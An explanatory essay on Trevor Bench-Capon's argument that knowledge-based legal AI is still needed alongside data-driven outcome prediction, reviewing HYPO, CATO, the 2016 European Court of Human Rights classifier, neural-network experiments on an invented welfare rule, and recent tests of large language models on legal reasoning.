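# Trevor Bench-Capon's Defence of Knowledge-Based AI and Law against Data-Driven Prediction

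## What is "good old fashioned AI and law", and what was Bench-Capon defending it against?

Good old fashioned AI and law, or GOFAIL, is Trevor Bench-Capon's name for legal AI in which people write down what legal experts know as explicit rules, factors and arguments, and a program reasons with them. Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, has worked on such programs since the 1980s. In *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law* (2020), he defended this approach against a newer one, in which an algorithm learns from a large collection of past decisions. He concluded that the older approach did not yet have a real rival for supporting legal decisions and predicting outcomes.

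The claim is narrower than the title suggests, because Bench-Capon accepts machine learning for several legal tasks. One is e-discovery, the search through many thousands of documents for those that matter to a lawsuit. A program that flags too many documents does little harm there, lawyers can check its choices against an agreed standard, and the topic of the search may stay the same even when the law changes. He also expects machine learning to suit indexing and sorting documents into clusters. He objects to using it to support decisions on cases, which he regards as the heart of the field, though he qualifies this with "not yet". Some of his reasons concern what programs could do in 2020 and can go out of date, but others concern what a legal decision is, and better software would not obviously resolve those.

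### Experts, factors and precedents

A typical GOFAIL project centred on a lawyer and a computer specialist. The specialist drew out the lawyer's knowledge and put it into a form that a computer could execute. This produced a knowledge-based system, a program that reaches conclusions by applying explicitly encoded knowledge. Researchers who worked this way held their first international conference in Boston in 1987 and had their own journal by 1992. Bench-Capon recalls in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2022) that reasoning with legal cases was among the topics of the journal's first issue and has stayed central.

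Cases are harder to encode than statutes. A statute already looks something like a set of rules. Case law consists of precedents, earlier decisions that guide or bind later ones, and two cases that a lawyer considers alike may have no facts in common. Bench-Capon's history of the field, *HYPO's Legacy* (2017), gives the example of a famous line of cases in which the courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because all of them were dangerous though none looked it. A program that compares cases therefore needs a layer of description between the raw facts and the verdict. In most of this work that layer consists of factors, which are legally relevant features of a case that each favour one side.

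Take the American law of trade secrets, the standard test area for these systems. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987) the plaintiff claimed as his secret the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. He had taken security measures, a factor for the plaintiff. The defendants replied that others could easily duplicate the recipe, a factor for the defendant. The Alabama court weighed the two and found for Mason. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, shows how a program can use that result. The case yields two rules and a ranking:

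- if the plaintiff took security measures, find for the plaintiff;
- if others could work out the information from the product, find for the defendant;
- where both rules apply, the first outranks the second.

A later plaintiff whose product is easy to copy can now cite *Mason*. But Mason's product was also unique, which favoured him too, so a later defendant might argue that security measures were enough only in combination with uniqueness. Bench-Capon finds no mention of uniqueness in the court's reasoning on this point and concludes that security measures were enough alone. Reaching that conclusion takes a person who can read a judgment, and GOFAIL depends on such people throughout.

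Precedents also leave most questions open. The best-known catalogue has 13 factors for each side, which gives 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, possible combinations per side and more than 67 million ways of setting one side's combination against the other's. No body of decided cases comes close to ranking them all. But the program can nearly always find the arguments each side could make.

HYPO, the system that set this pattern, grew out of Kevin Ashley's doctoral work with Edwina Rissland at Amherst, Massachusetts, in the 1980s. It described trade-secret cases along 13 "dimensions". Three were scales running from one party's best position to the other's, such as the number of people to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. The other ten were in effect yes-or-no points, such as whether the plaintiff and the defendant had a non-disclosure agreement. HYPO then built an argument in three steps.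 One side cites the most similar precedent decided in its favour. The opponent points to differences between that precedent and the new case, or cites a precedent that went the other way. The first side then answers. HYPO did this with very few cases. Bench-Capon put the number at 33 in 2017 and at "fewer than 30" a year later.

Ashley then moved to Pittsburgh and, with Vincent Aleven, built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish one case from another. CATO replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, each either present or absent and each favouring one side, and it held 148 cases. It also arranged the factors in hierarchies under issues, the questions on which the outcome of a case depends. The hierarchies let the program judge whether a difference between cases matters. If the defendant in the precedent used deception and the defendant in the new case bribed an employee, the difference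 matters little, since both are improper ways of getting at a secret. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, still use all 26 factors as the reference for examining what large language models represent internally.

The third system, Issue-Based Prediction or IBP, came from Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus, who joined CATO's issues into one logical structure. The plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that he tried to keep it secret, and that the defendant either obtained it by improper means or used it in breach of a confidential relationship. IBP uses factors and precedents to settle each issue, then combines the answers to predict who wins. GOFAIL therefore includes outcome prediction, and by Bench-Capon's account its programs often get more than 90% of cases right. He objects to prediction that makes no use of encoded legal knowledge.

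### The "AI judge" of 2016

The rival method is supervised learning. Its users give a program many examples, each with the right answer but not the reasons for it, and the program adjusts numerical weights until its answers match as many of the given ones as possible. They then test it on new examples.

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, applied this to the court that hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. They collected 584 cases: 250 on Article 3, which prohibits torture and degrading treatment, 80 on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, and 254 on Article 8, which protects private and family life. For each article, they balanced violations and non-violations by taking every case from the smaller group and drawing an equal number at random from the larger, so guessing would be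 right 50% of the time.

They took the text of the court's published judgments and removed the part that announces the result. They counted the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words in the remaining text, and grouped sequences that tend to appear in the same cases into 30 "topics". They fed these numbers into a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the best boundary between two classes. In the simple linear version they used, each word sequence or topic has a weight, which is positive if it counts towards a violation and negative if it counts against one. The program multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts the outcome from the side of the boundary on which the total falls. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times so that every case was used once for testing.

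The most accurate predictions combined the topics with the court's account of the circumstances of the case. They were right 79% of the time on average, with 75% for Article 3, 84% for Article 6 and 78% for Article 8. The Article 6 figure rests on the fewest cases, only 80, so four more mistakes would have lowered it by five points. Predictions from the sections containing legal argument were the least accurate, at 62%. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for the view that judges respond to facts more than to legal rules, but they were cautious because many of the judgments in their collection had no such section.

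A real forecast would have to start from the application that a complainant sends to the court. Aletras and colleagues had no access to applications, so they used published judgments instead. The court itself writes the account of the circumstances in a judgment, and they acknowledged that the court might word the facts to suit the outcome it preferred, though they gave reasons to think the risk was limited.

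Little of this caution reached the newspapers. The Guardian called the software an AI judge and said it could "weigh up legal evidence and moral questions of right and wrong", but the software added up weighted word frequencies, which is not weighing evidence in any sense a court would recognise. The trade site Legal Futures ran the story as *The robot judge*, although the same article reported that Aletras did not see AI replacing judges or lawyers. He and his colleagues had suggested a tool for spotting patterns and prioritising cases that were likely to be violations.

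Bench-Capon mainly opposed the expectation that programs trained on enough past decisions would make encoded legal knowledge unnecessary, but he also disagreed with Aletras and colleagues, who thought a program that learns from text alone could be a useful predictor. He thought their program's 79% accuracy was too low for work on legal decisions, and he was unimpressed that the closest thing it offered to an explanation was a list of heavily weighted words.

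### From a workshop note to a birthday volume

He first set out his objections in *Legal Cases: Argumentation versus ML*, a short note for a workshop in 2018. The question was an old one. A law review article of 1976 had already asked whether computers could or should replace judges, and by the mid-1980s the settled view was that they could help lawyers but not replace them. AI and law researchers worked on that basis for two or three decades. Then larger data sets, faster computers and better algorithms brought the idea of replacement back, "at least in the popular mind". To mark off the older work Bench-Capon adapted a phrase of the philosopher John Haugeland, who had called AI that reasons with explicit symbols "good old fashioned AI". The note makes seven points:

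1. Machine learning classifies past decisions, whereas a court makes a rule to guide future ones.
2. A learning system need not explain itself, and in law the explanation is what matters.
3. Courts do not measure success as a percentage of correct answers.
4. Learning needs many ordinary cases, while case law develops through a few hard ones.
5. Attitudes and legal doctrine change, so past cases are not all equally relevant.
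6. Past decisions contain noise, prejudice included.
7. A new rule needs an argument behind it, often one about purposes or values.

The 2020 paper keeps all seven, swaps the second and third, and gives each its own section. It appeared in *International Trends in Legal Informatics*, a volume for the sixtieth birthday of the legal scholar Erich Schweighofer, and the occasion influenced the text. Schweighofer had worked with a computer specialist, Werner Winiwarter, in the kind of partnership that Bench-Capon wanted to defend. He had also used learning techniques to index and cluster documents while others were trying neural networks on legal decisions. In conceding tasks like these to machine learning, Bench-Capon was partly complimenting his friend's judgment.

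In 2020 Bench-Capon added a comparison with chess. Deep Blue, the first computer to beat a world champion, judged positions by a formula that chess experts had helped to write. DeepMind's later program, AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself and used nothing from centuries of chess writing, and the same method worked for Go. Bench-Capon asks whether a machine could teach itself law in the same way, which would make his own skill obsolete. He answers that law is a social construct whose data people dispute, reinterpret and change, so success in other fields is a poor guide to success in law.

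AlphaZero and the human rights classifier are only loosely comparable. AlphaZero could produce its own training material because the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas the classifier learned from outcomes that human judges had already decided. But neither program was built by encoding what an expert knew, a step Bench-Capon thought law could not do without.

Bench-Capon was interested in argument before he worked on law. In *The Long and Winding Road*, a memoir of forty years' work on argumentation, he describes his doctorate in philosophical theology, where he came to think it was a mistake to read the classic arguments for the existence of God as attempted proofs. He holds that an argument needs an audience to accept it, unlike a proof, which is complete in itself. He then joined the civil service as a trainee policy maker. Officials there prepared the arguments for and against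 a proposal, and the minister chose between them, not always for the reasons later given to the public.

When Bench-Capon moved to Imperial College, his colleagues in logic programming saw a knowledge-based system as a set of axioms from which a computer proves consequences. He saw it as a set of an expert's rules of thumb, which gave reasons to believe a conclusion and were only as good as the expert. Such a program could justify both a claim and its opposite. Bench-Capon thought this was good because it left the user in the minister's position, with the arguments laid out and the choice still to make, though it was a defect for anyone who wanted proofs. Generating the arguments turned out to be fairly straightforward, but helping the user choose between them was hard.

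## Why does he say that a correct prediction is not a justification?

Bench-Capon holds that in law a decision matters less than its justification, meaning the legal reasons why people should accept it. A program can predict the decision without giving any such reasons. He also argues that a judge who has to choose between two arguments gets little help from knowing which of them usually wins. Three of his seven objections to outcome prediction defend this view. They concern explanation, the meaning of success, and disputes over which rule a court should adopt.

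### Explanation

The argument from explanation has three premises:

1. A judge who explains a decision gives a rule and also the reason why courts should follow that rule.
2. A program that has learned a rule from past cases can cite in its favour only the number of cases that fit it.
3. That number always leaves room for doubt about whether the rule applies to the case at hand.

If all three are true, a learned rule does not justify a decision, however often it yields the right outcome.

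Bench-Capon's main example was the 2016 human rights classifier, whose developers published lists of the 20 most frequent words in its topics. One list that counted towards a violation of Article 6 begins "court, applicant, article, judgment, case, law, proceeding" and later includes January, February and September. Almost any judgment contains words like these, and no lawyer would offer them to a court as grounds for a decision. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, made the same complaint about Article 8, where the most predictive topic prominently featured "son", "body", "result" and "russian". They warned that if the court used such a program to decide which complaints to hear first, it might put sons ahead of daughters and Russians ahead of Poles.

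The lists show only how little a program learns about law by counting words. This does not establish the second premise for machine learning in general. Bench-Capon knew that other programs learn rules a person can read, and he had worked on some himself. He objects that these rules still need reasons behind them. His own experiments in 1993 had also shown that a network can predict very accurately while missing part of the rule.

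Suppose a program finds that plaintiffs who took security measures won 130 of 150 trade-secret cases. A defendant can reply that her case may be like the 20 that plaintiffs lost. A single case such as *Mason* is harder to answer, because the court explained why the ease of copying did not defeat the claim. One precedent may be enough to justify a decision, because its authority comes from the standing of the court and the quality of the argument.

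Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bollegala recount in *Explanation in AI and law* (2020) that explanation has been central to legal AI since the field began. A year later Bench-Capon proposed a program that would explain a case the way law schools teach students to analyse one, by stating the issue, the rule, how the rule applies, and the conclusion. The program looks for the most specific questions on which each side has a factor in its favour, and leaves out everything that nobody contests.

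He worked through *Boeing v. Sierracin* (1987) as an example. Boeing had given Sierracin its drawings for cockpit windows under more than 270 contracts with a confidentiality clause. When Boeing stopped buying, Sierracin went on making the windows to sell as spare parts. The explanation for Boeing's win picks out two issues:

- Boeing had disclosed the information to outsiders, but under restrictions. An earlier ranking of those two factors settles that it had protected its secret adequately.
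- Boeing had disclosed the information to Sierracin in negotiations, but Sierracin knew that it was confidential. Another precedent ranks the knowledge above the disclosure.

A user who does not see why an issue matters can type "So?" to move up towards the final verdict, or "Why?" to move down towards the facts.

The precedent cited for the first issue dates from 1993, six years after the decision it helps to explain, so the Washington court cannot have relied on it. This does little harm to Bench-Capon's purpose, because the explanation is meant to show that the result fits the law, and a later case can show that too. But it means that even his model explanation does not record what persuaded the judges.

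He supports the design with Tim Miller's survey of research on explanation. Miller found that good explanations contrast one outcome with another, select a few salient points, suit the listener, and rarely appeal to probabilities. The issue-based explanations do all of this. However, Miller's findings are about what people find satisfying, and people can be satisfied by an explanation that is legally wrong.

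### Success

A classifier succeeds when its answers match the known ones, but Bench-Capon argues that a judge's ruling has no known answer to match. The judge has the power to decide what the law is in the case before her, so there is no independent "fact of the matter", and a new rule always classifies its own case correctly. The ruling's success depends on whether it later survives an appeal and whether other lawyers accept it, so it needs a justification that persuades them. He concludes that percentages cannot measure success in judging.

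He writes that nobody would accept a program known to decide 20% of cases wrongly, and that systems that support legal decisions should come closer to the accuracy of 90% or more that GOFAIL programs often reach. But it is hard to see how a program could decide any cases wrongly if there is no fact of the matter.

The two claims are consistent only if the percentages measure agreement with what courts did. On that reading, 90% is better than 80% for anyone who wants a forecast, and GOFAIL is judged by the same test as its rivals, but its score is not evidence that a GOFAIL program would decide cases well. The premise that cases have no right answers is also too broad. It is plausible for hard cases, in which a court makes a new rule, but much less so for routine ones. Bench-Capon himself complains of high error rates in decisions on welfare benefits, which implies that those cases have right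 answers.

A ruling is not good merely because it matches past or future rulings. Bex and Prakken illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2021). Suppose every judge had to follow the same program in every case. The program's accuracy would rise to 100%, and people would start to treat its predictions as the correct law, even though nobody had given a better reason for any decision.

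### From a class of cases to one case

Bex and Prakken, who work on AI and law at Utrecht University, also explain why a judge cannot treat a program's accuracy as the probability that this case should go the predicted way. Suppose 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If all you know about a man is that he is called Giovanni, 80% is a sensible estimate of the probability that he is Italian. It is no longer sensible once you learn that his surname is Dutch. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The frequency in a class gives the probability for one member only if you know nothing else relevant about that member. A judge always knows more about a case than the program's prediction, because she has the case file.

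The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor asked Bex and Prakken what would follow if research showed that judges make fewer mistakes when they always follow the program than when they study each case. They answer that it depends on what courts are for. A bank that wants to limit its losses can sensibly decide on loans using statistics, even if it turns away some customers who would have repaid, but a customer wants the bank to look at her own circumstances. Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to a legal system following a program that demonstrably minimises errors over the long run, if that is what the system has chosen to aim for. But they think most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case, and that changing this would be a decision of legal policy.

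This concession is larger than it looks, because it makes the case against prediction depend partly on a choice that a legislature could reverse, at least for routine decisions, where it makes sense to count mistakes.

It also allows that predictions can be useful to people who are not judges. A gambler betting on a lawsuit should take the prediction seriously because he often knows nothing else about the case, and a person without a lawyer may know little more. Zeleznikow (2023), in *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning*, argues that prediction particularly suits people who represent themselves or rely on legal aid. In the 1990s he and Andrew Stranieri built Split-Up, which forecast how an Australian judge would divide a couple's property after divorce. Three people recorded 94 variables from 103 judgments, and neural networks learned from this data how judges weigh the circumstances.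 There were 13 possible divisions, so a near miss did the user less harm than a wrong answer would in a yes-or-no matter such as asylum.

A forecast like this is useful to a couple deciding whether to settle, and nothing in Bench-Capon's argument counts against using it that way. However, people without legal training are the least likely to notice a detail in their case, such as a Dutch surname, that could make the forecast unreliable. Pasquale and Cashwell also expect richer litigants to get the best predictive tools, which would widen the gap that Zeleznikow hopes to narrow.

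Bex and Prakken accept that a knowledge-based system can explain its predictions in legal terms, because it makes them by applying a model of legal reasoning. But they argue that even for these systems, a high score on test cases does not show that the explanations are good law. Legal experts would have to rate the explanations, as doctors once rated the advice of the medical program MYCIN, and separate trials would have to test whether judges decide better after reading them. Bex and Prakken found that such studies are rare, partly, they think, because an accuracy score is so easy to compute.

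### Which rule, and whose reasons?

The third argument starts from US Supreme Court hearings, where much of the time goes on trying to formulate a suitable rule. Majority and dissenting judges often defend different rules. They may agree on the facts but disagree about what a law is for, or about how far one value should give way to another. Bench-Capon argues that anyone who wants to support such decisions must be able to produce arguments about purposes and values, and in 2020 he found it "hard to see" how machine learning would produce them.

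That part is now dated. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue it. They included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all current in the second half of 2026. The models read a majority opinion and a dissent from each of 110 Supreme Court cases and answered 14 questions about each opinion, such as whether the judge followed the text of a law or its purpose. Three annotators with legal training answered the same questions. On the five questions where the annotators agreed most, including the one about text and purpose, they agreed with one another 76–81% of the time, and the models agreed with them 75–79% of the time on average.

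The researchers then gave each model a profile of an unnamed judge, drawn from the judge's earlier opinions, and asked how that judge would answer the central question in a new case. Each case had one judge on either side, so a model that ignored the profile would score 50%. The models averaged 61.7%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%. Without any profile, their answers matched the court's ruling 91% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues attribute mostly to recall of famous decisions. That 91% is a clear example of correct answers with no justification behind them. The profile results are more interesting because they suggest that models can make some use of a judge's outlook, but predicting which side a judge will take is still a different task from arguing that the judge should take it.

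All this assumes that the reasons judges give are worth having. The American legal realists of the early twentieth century doubted it. Many of them thought that judges decide on grounds of policy, ideology or interest and then write a legal justification to cover the result. More recently, a Wisconsin official used a similar argument to defend a secret sentencing program, saying that a judge's head is "a black box, too". If this objection is right, a program that predicts well loses nothing of value by giving no reasons.

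Pasquale and Cashwell reply that a judge must explain an important decision, and that people can question and rebuke judges and their clerks. This shows that the published reasons are useful even if they were not the real ones, though it does not show that they were. A higher court can test the reasons and find them inadequate, and later courts can follow or distinguish them. Bench-Capon's account of *Boeing*, for example, does not depend on what the judges were thinking.

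I think the reply works, but it makes language models harder to criticize. If reasons can justify a decision without having caused it, then we can't reject a language model's reasons just because they may not have caused its answer.

### Reasons written by language models

The claim that a learned system can only cite numbers of cases is no longer true, because language models can write fluent legal argument on request. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models write 1,200 arguments for the two sides of 15 appeals on which the human judges had split. The main argument was most often about the purpose of the law for all four models, though only by a small margin for one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four, also sorted the arguments, and it matched human labels for the main argument only half the time, so the exact shares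 are unreliable.

Whether the arguments are good is a separate question. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on puzzles such as whether to believe that the train is late if Alice says it is and Bob says Alice is lying. The puzzles used chains of witnesses, some with at least 25. GPT-4o-mini got 54% of the simple chains right, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 52%. These models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

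Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, set a test much closer to GOFAIL. They generated pairs of trade-secret cases with four of CATO's factors each, and gave models the factors ready-made, together with the hierarchy that links them to issues. There were three tasks, with 253 examples of each. The five models that reason at length before answering, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored as follows:

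| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| List the differences that could weaken the precedent | 100% |
| Judge whether a lawyer could play a given difference up or down | 65–92% |
| Find every difference that a lawyer could play up and the opponent could not play down | 11–34% |

The last task was strict, since one omission made the whole answer wrong. A GOFAIL system would still be right every time on this test, because an explicit program produced the answer key by applying the rules. All the models date from 2025, and there appear to be no published results for newer ones. Models have improved quickly, so the low scores are weak evidence about what the best ones can do now.

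Another question is whether the reasons a model writes affect its verdict. Suttle and Lillis, who come closest to addressing this, showed opposing arguments to 20 set-ups of models acting as judge, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each advocate model argued for a randomly assigned side, so its skill alone should not have decided who won. The stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. This is not a serious fault, since a judge ought to respond to better arguments.

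The order of the arguments ought to make no difference. When the researchers swapped it, the winner changed in 11–58% of trials overall and in 11–18% for the large commercial models. Some of this may be ordinary randomness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro for this test, changed its verdict in 11% of trials, but it also departed from its usual answer about one time in ten when given no arguments. Randomness is a less likely explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which, with its larger thinking allowance, gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments but changed its verdict in 18% of trials after the swap. Suttle and Lillis also noticed that a model's reasoning occasionally went against the party it named as winner.

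None of this directly tests whether the written reasons drove the verdict. Testing that would require altering a reason and seeing whether the verdict changed as it should. But if a model's verdict depends on who spoke first, it is influenced by something the model would never write down as a reason.

Bex and Prakken recommend asking experts to judge the reasons, but this is difficult too. Suttle and Lillis showed two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments and asked which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, about 10 more than would be expected by chance.

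How much this matters depends on who reads the output. Bex and Prakken compare a system that explains its predictions to a law journal. In their view, a court decides whether the system is worth consulting, and a judge then weighs its explanations and ignores the fact that a program predicted the outcome. For a judge who works that way, a good argument from a language model is as useful as one from anywhere else. A litigant without a lawyer cannot check the argument, and an agency that lets the model decide has chosen not to check it. Both need some assurance that the stated reasons produced the result. A GOFAIL program can provide this because it computes its answer from the rules and factors it cites.

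## What can a program learn from past decisions?

A program can learn to reproduce past decisions almost perfectly and still miss part of the rule behind them. Bench-Capon found this in experiments he reported in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), long before he argued against outcome prediction. The experiments used neural networks, which pass inputs through layers of simple units that combine them using learned weights. He trained the networks on decisions about an invented welfare benefit, so he knew the true rule and could check whether a network had found it.

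The benefit helped pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

- be of pensionable age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men;
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
- be married to the patient;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or further away if the patient was an out-patient.

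Twelve features of each case were relevant to these conditions, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. He generated 2,400 training cases, half of them successful claims. Of the 1,200 refusals, he designed 200 to fail each condition and gave their other features random values. He trained three networks, with one, two and three layers of units between input and output. They classified between 98.75% and 99.25% of 2,000 new cases correctly.

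He then tested the networks on claimants who met every condition except possibly the one about age. The two smaller networks granted the benefit at almost any age, even to children. The largest took some account of age and sex, but it set the age limits far too low, and 15 years apart for men and women instead of five. It also had the lowest score of the three. None of them took any account of distance and patient type.

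### How a network can miss two conditions and score 99%

Most refused claimants failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon assumed that a claimant with random features fails any given condition half the time. A network that applies only four of the six conditions would then correctly refuse all 800 claimants designed to fail one of those four. Another 400 were designed to fail one of the other two conditions. The network would wrongly accept one of these only if the claimant happened to pass all four conditions it applies, which has a 1 in 16 chance. It would therefore make 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of just under 99%.

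When Bench-Capon tested the networks on refusals that failed only one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. After he retrained them on refusals of this kind, the largest network never learned the task properly, but the other two improved a good deal. They now put the age limit at 45 for women and 50 for men. Both limits were 15 years too low, but the five-year gap was correct. These two networks also responded to distance, though they changed their decisions at 40 miles instead of 50.

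On the original test, the smallest network scored 99.25% both before and after retraining, even though it had ignored two conditions the first time and roughly learned them the second time. Bench-Capon could see the difference only because he had written the rule and knew what to look for.

He also tried to recover the rule by training a network in reverse, from outcomes to features. Most of the relevant features stood out, but two irrelevant ones ranked above the claimant's sex. Distance and patient type did not stand out, because either can take any value as long as the combination is right.

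Real data might be better suited to learning than Bench-Capon's first training set. People seldom claim a benefit when they fail most of its conditions, so real claimants who are refused may tend to fail only one or two. Bench-Capon thought this plausible but not certain, because it assumes that claimants roughly know the conditions.

The legal scholar Dan Hunter objected in 1999 that the experiment was not really about law, because the cases came from rules that someone had already written down. No court in the experiment ever changed the law or weighed one precedent against another, but this should have made the task easier. The rule was fixed and every training case was decided correctly, neither of which can be expected of real decisions.

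### The same experiment with more data

Neural networks improved enormously after 1993, and 2,400 cases is a small training set by modern standards. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, therefore repeated the experiment with current software and with up to 50,000 cases, averaging the results over 50 runs. They also built two special test sets of 40,000 cases each. In one, only age and sex could make a claim fail, and in the other only distance and patient type could. Their smallest network scored as follows:

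| Training cases | Ordinary test | Refusals failing one condition | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, most refusals failing several conditions | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000, most refusals failing several conditions | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000, every refusal failing exactly one | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A program that granted every claim would score 42.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test, so the networks in the first row had learned almost nothing about either condition. Training on twenty times as much data helped, but training on claims refused for failing one condition helped much more. With only 2,400 cases, it raised the age and distance scores by roughly 30 points, though accuracy on the ordinary test slipped to about 96%.

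The 99.8% in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because a program that applied only the four conditions on contributions, marriage, absence and capital would also get about 99.8% right. With the ranges that Steging and colleagues used, a random claimant passes all four only about 1.4% of the time. Refusals in this data failed 4.1 conditions on average, more than Bench-Capon's estimate implies.

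The networks could learn the two difficult conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and all the irrelevant features, accuracy was about 98% or higher on both special tests. In the full version, ignoring the two difficult conditions caused so few mistakes that training barely corrected the omission.

They found something similar with a real rule, the Dutch law on when a person must pay for damage caused by a wrongful act. They reduced it to ten yes-or-no features, which allow 1,024 different cases, and trained networks on 500 examples covering about a third of those cases. The networks were right 98–99% of the time on ordinary tests. One requirement of the law is that the act can be imputed to the person, for instance because the person was at fault. On a test of this requirement alone, the networks scored 91–94%, compared with 87.5% for always answering "yes".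 They report that the largest network misjudged 87.5% of non-imputable acts, but the network's accuracy on the test implies at most about 68%. On either figure, the network missed much of the requirement.

Steging and colleagues propose special test sets as a check on any learned system. The check works, but writing the tests requires the same legal expertise that GOFAIL needs. Testing a few important conditions should still take less work than encoding a whole area of law.

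### Do models trained on real judgments follow legal reasoning?

Nobody has an answer key for real case law, so researchers have compared models with what judges wrote. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, trained four models on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. For each new case, they estimated how much each training case had influenced the prediction by calculating how the model's error would change if that training case counted slightly more. They compared the influential cases with the relevant precedents.

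The match was weak, with a highest correlation of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even that figure uses a broad definition of precedent, which included every earlier case with the same claims and the same result. For the precedents that judges had actually cited, no correlation exceeded 0.013. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because citations are so rare among all possible pairs of cases that the correlation could never have been large. A more informative result is that the model with the best predictions agreed less with precedent overall than the model with the worst.

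Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) examined a similar model in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*. The passages that most affected its predictions barely correlated with those that judges referred to in their rulings; none of the correlations was stronger than 0.094. Removing legal concepts from the model's internal representation of a case, including concepts that legal annotators had marked for Article 6, hardly changed its performance. The model also identified only 87 of the 842 instances in which an applicant alleged a violation and the court found none.

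These results come from an older generation of models. Later work has moved to large language models. In a master's thesis, Fernandes reached 73% accuracy on cases from the same court with GPT-4o, which has itself long been superseded. Given the 1993 experiment, it would be a mistake to infer what the model had learned from its accuracy alone.

### Hard cases

Bench-Capon's 1993 experiment supports his later point that hard cases, which lie at the edges of a concept, are important. The networks learned the missing conditions only from refusals that failed exactly one condition, which are cases near the edge.

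GOFAIL programs need far fewer cases because people choose each case for the legal question it settles. IBP used 186, and half a dozen were enough for a line of disputes over who owns a hunted wild animal. Lawyers are similarly selective. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) notes that British law reports print about 2,500 judgments a year, less than 2% of the total. A program that gives every past decision equal weight treats a landmark ruling as just one of thousands of examples.

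This is a good reason to choose training cases carefully, but it does not rule out learning. A developer could give landmark cases more weight, or add invented borderline cases, as Steging and colleagues did. Both remedies again depend on someone who knows which cases matter.

### When the law changes

Bench-Capon's objection that programs learn only from past decisions is strongest when a court widens or narrows an old rule, or relies on something no earlier case considered. For example, a program trained on earlier decisions could not have learned the exception made in *Carroll v. United States* (1925), where the Supreme Court allowed officers to search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to suspect a crime.

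A program built by hand in 1924 would not have contained the exception either. Bench-Capon adds that a legal expert might sense where the law is heading, but this ability does not carry over to the programs experts write. GOFAIL's advantage comes after the ruling, when a person can add the exception because of a single case, whereas a program that learns from outcomes needs enough later cases to outweigh the old ones.

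Bench-Capon also objects that some old decisions apply doctrine that courts have since abandoned, and that a few have been expressly overruled. Someone with expertise must remove these, and the remaining cases may be too few to learn from.

Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling, then at the University of Groningen, measured how much time matters. They worked with the same court as Aletras and colleagues and used a similar program, but with more cases. When they mixed cases from all years, it was right 77% of the time on Articles 3, 6 and 8. They then trained it only on cases up to 2013 and tested it on later ones, again with equal numbers of violations and non-violations:

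| Training cases | Test cases | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2013 | 2014–2015 | 68% |
| Up to 2013 | 2016–2017 | 66% |
| Up to 2005 | 2016–2017 | 58% |
| Mixed years, same number as up to 2013 | Mixed years | 76% |

The last row shows that a shortage of training cases does not explain the fall from 77% to 68%. A shortage may explain much of the fall to 58%, because stopping at 2005 left less than half as many cases to learn from. The two-point difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, because each test used fewer than 300 cases.

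So predicting later cases is harder than the usual tests suggest, but the experiment does not show why. Changes in doctrine would lower the score, and so would changes in the countries or complaints before the court. The program may also have been learning legally irrelevant patterns. In a separate test, Medvedeva and her colleagues gave it only the judges' surnames, and it was right 65% of the time.

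### Facts written after the decision

Most of these experiments share a weakness with the 2016 classifier that makes prediction look easier than it is. The researchers took the facts of each case from the published judgment. Collenette and colleagues point out that a court writes its judgment to justify a decision it has already made. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues observe in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that most studies claiming to predict decisions only classify judgments that courts have already made.

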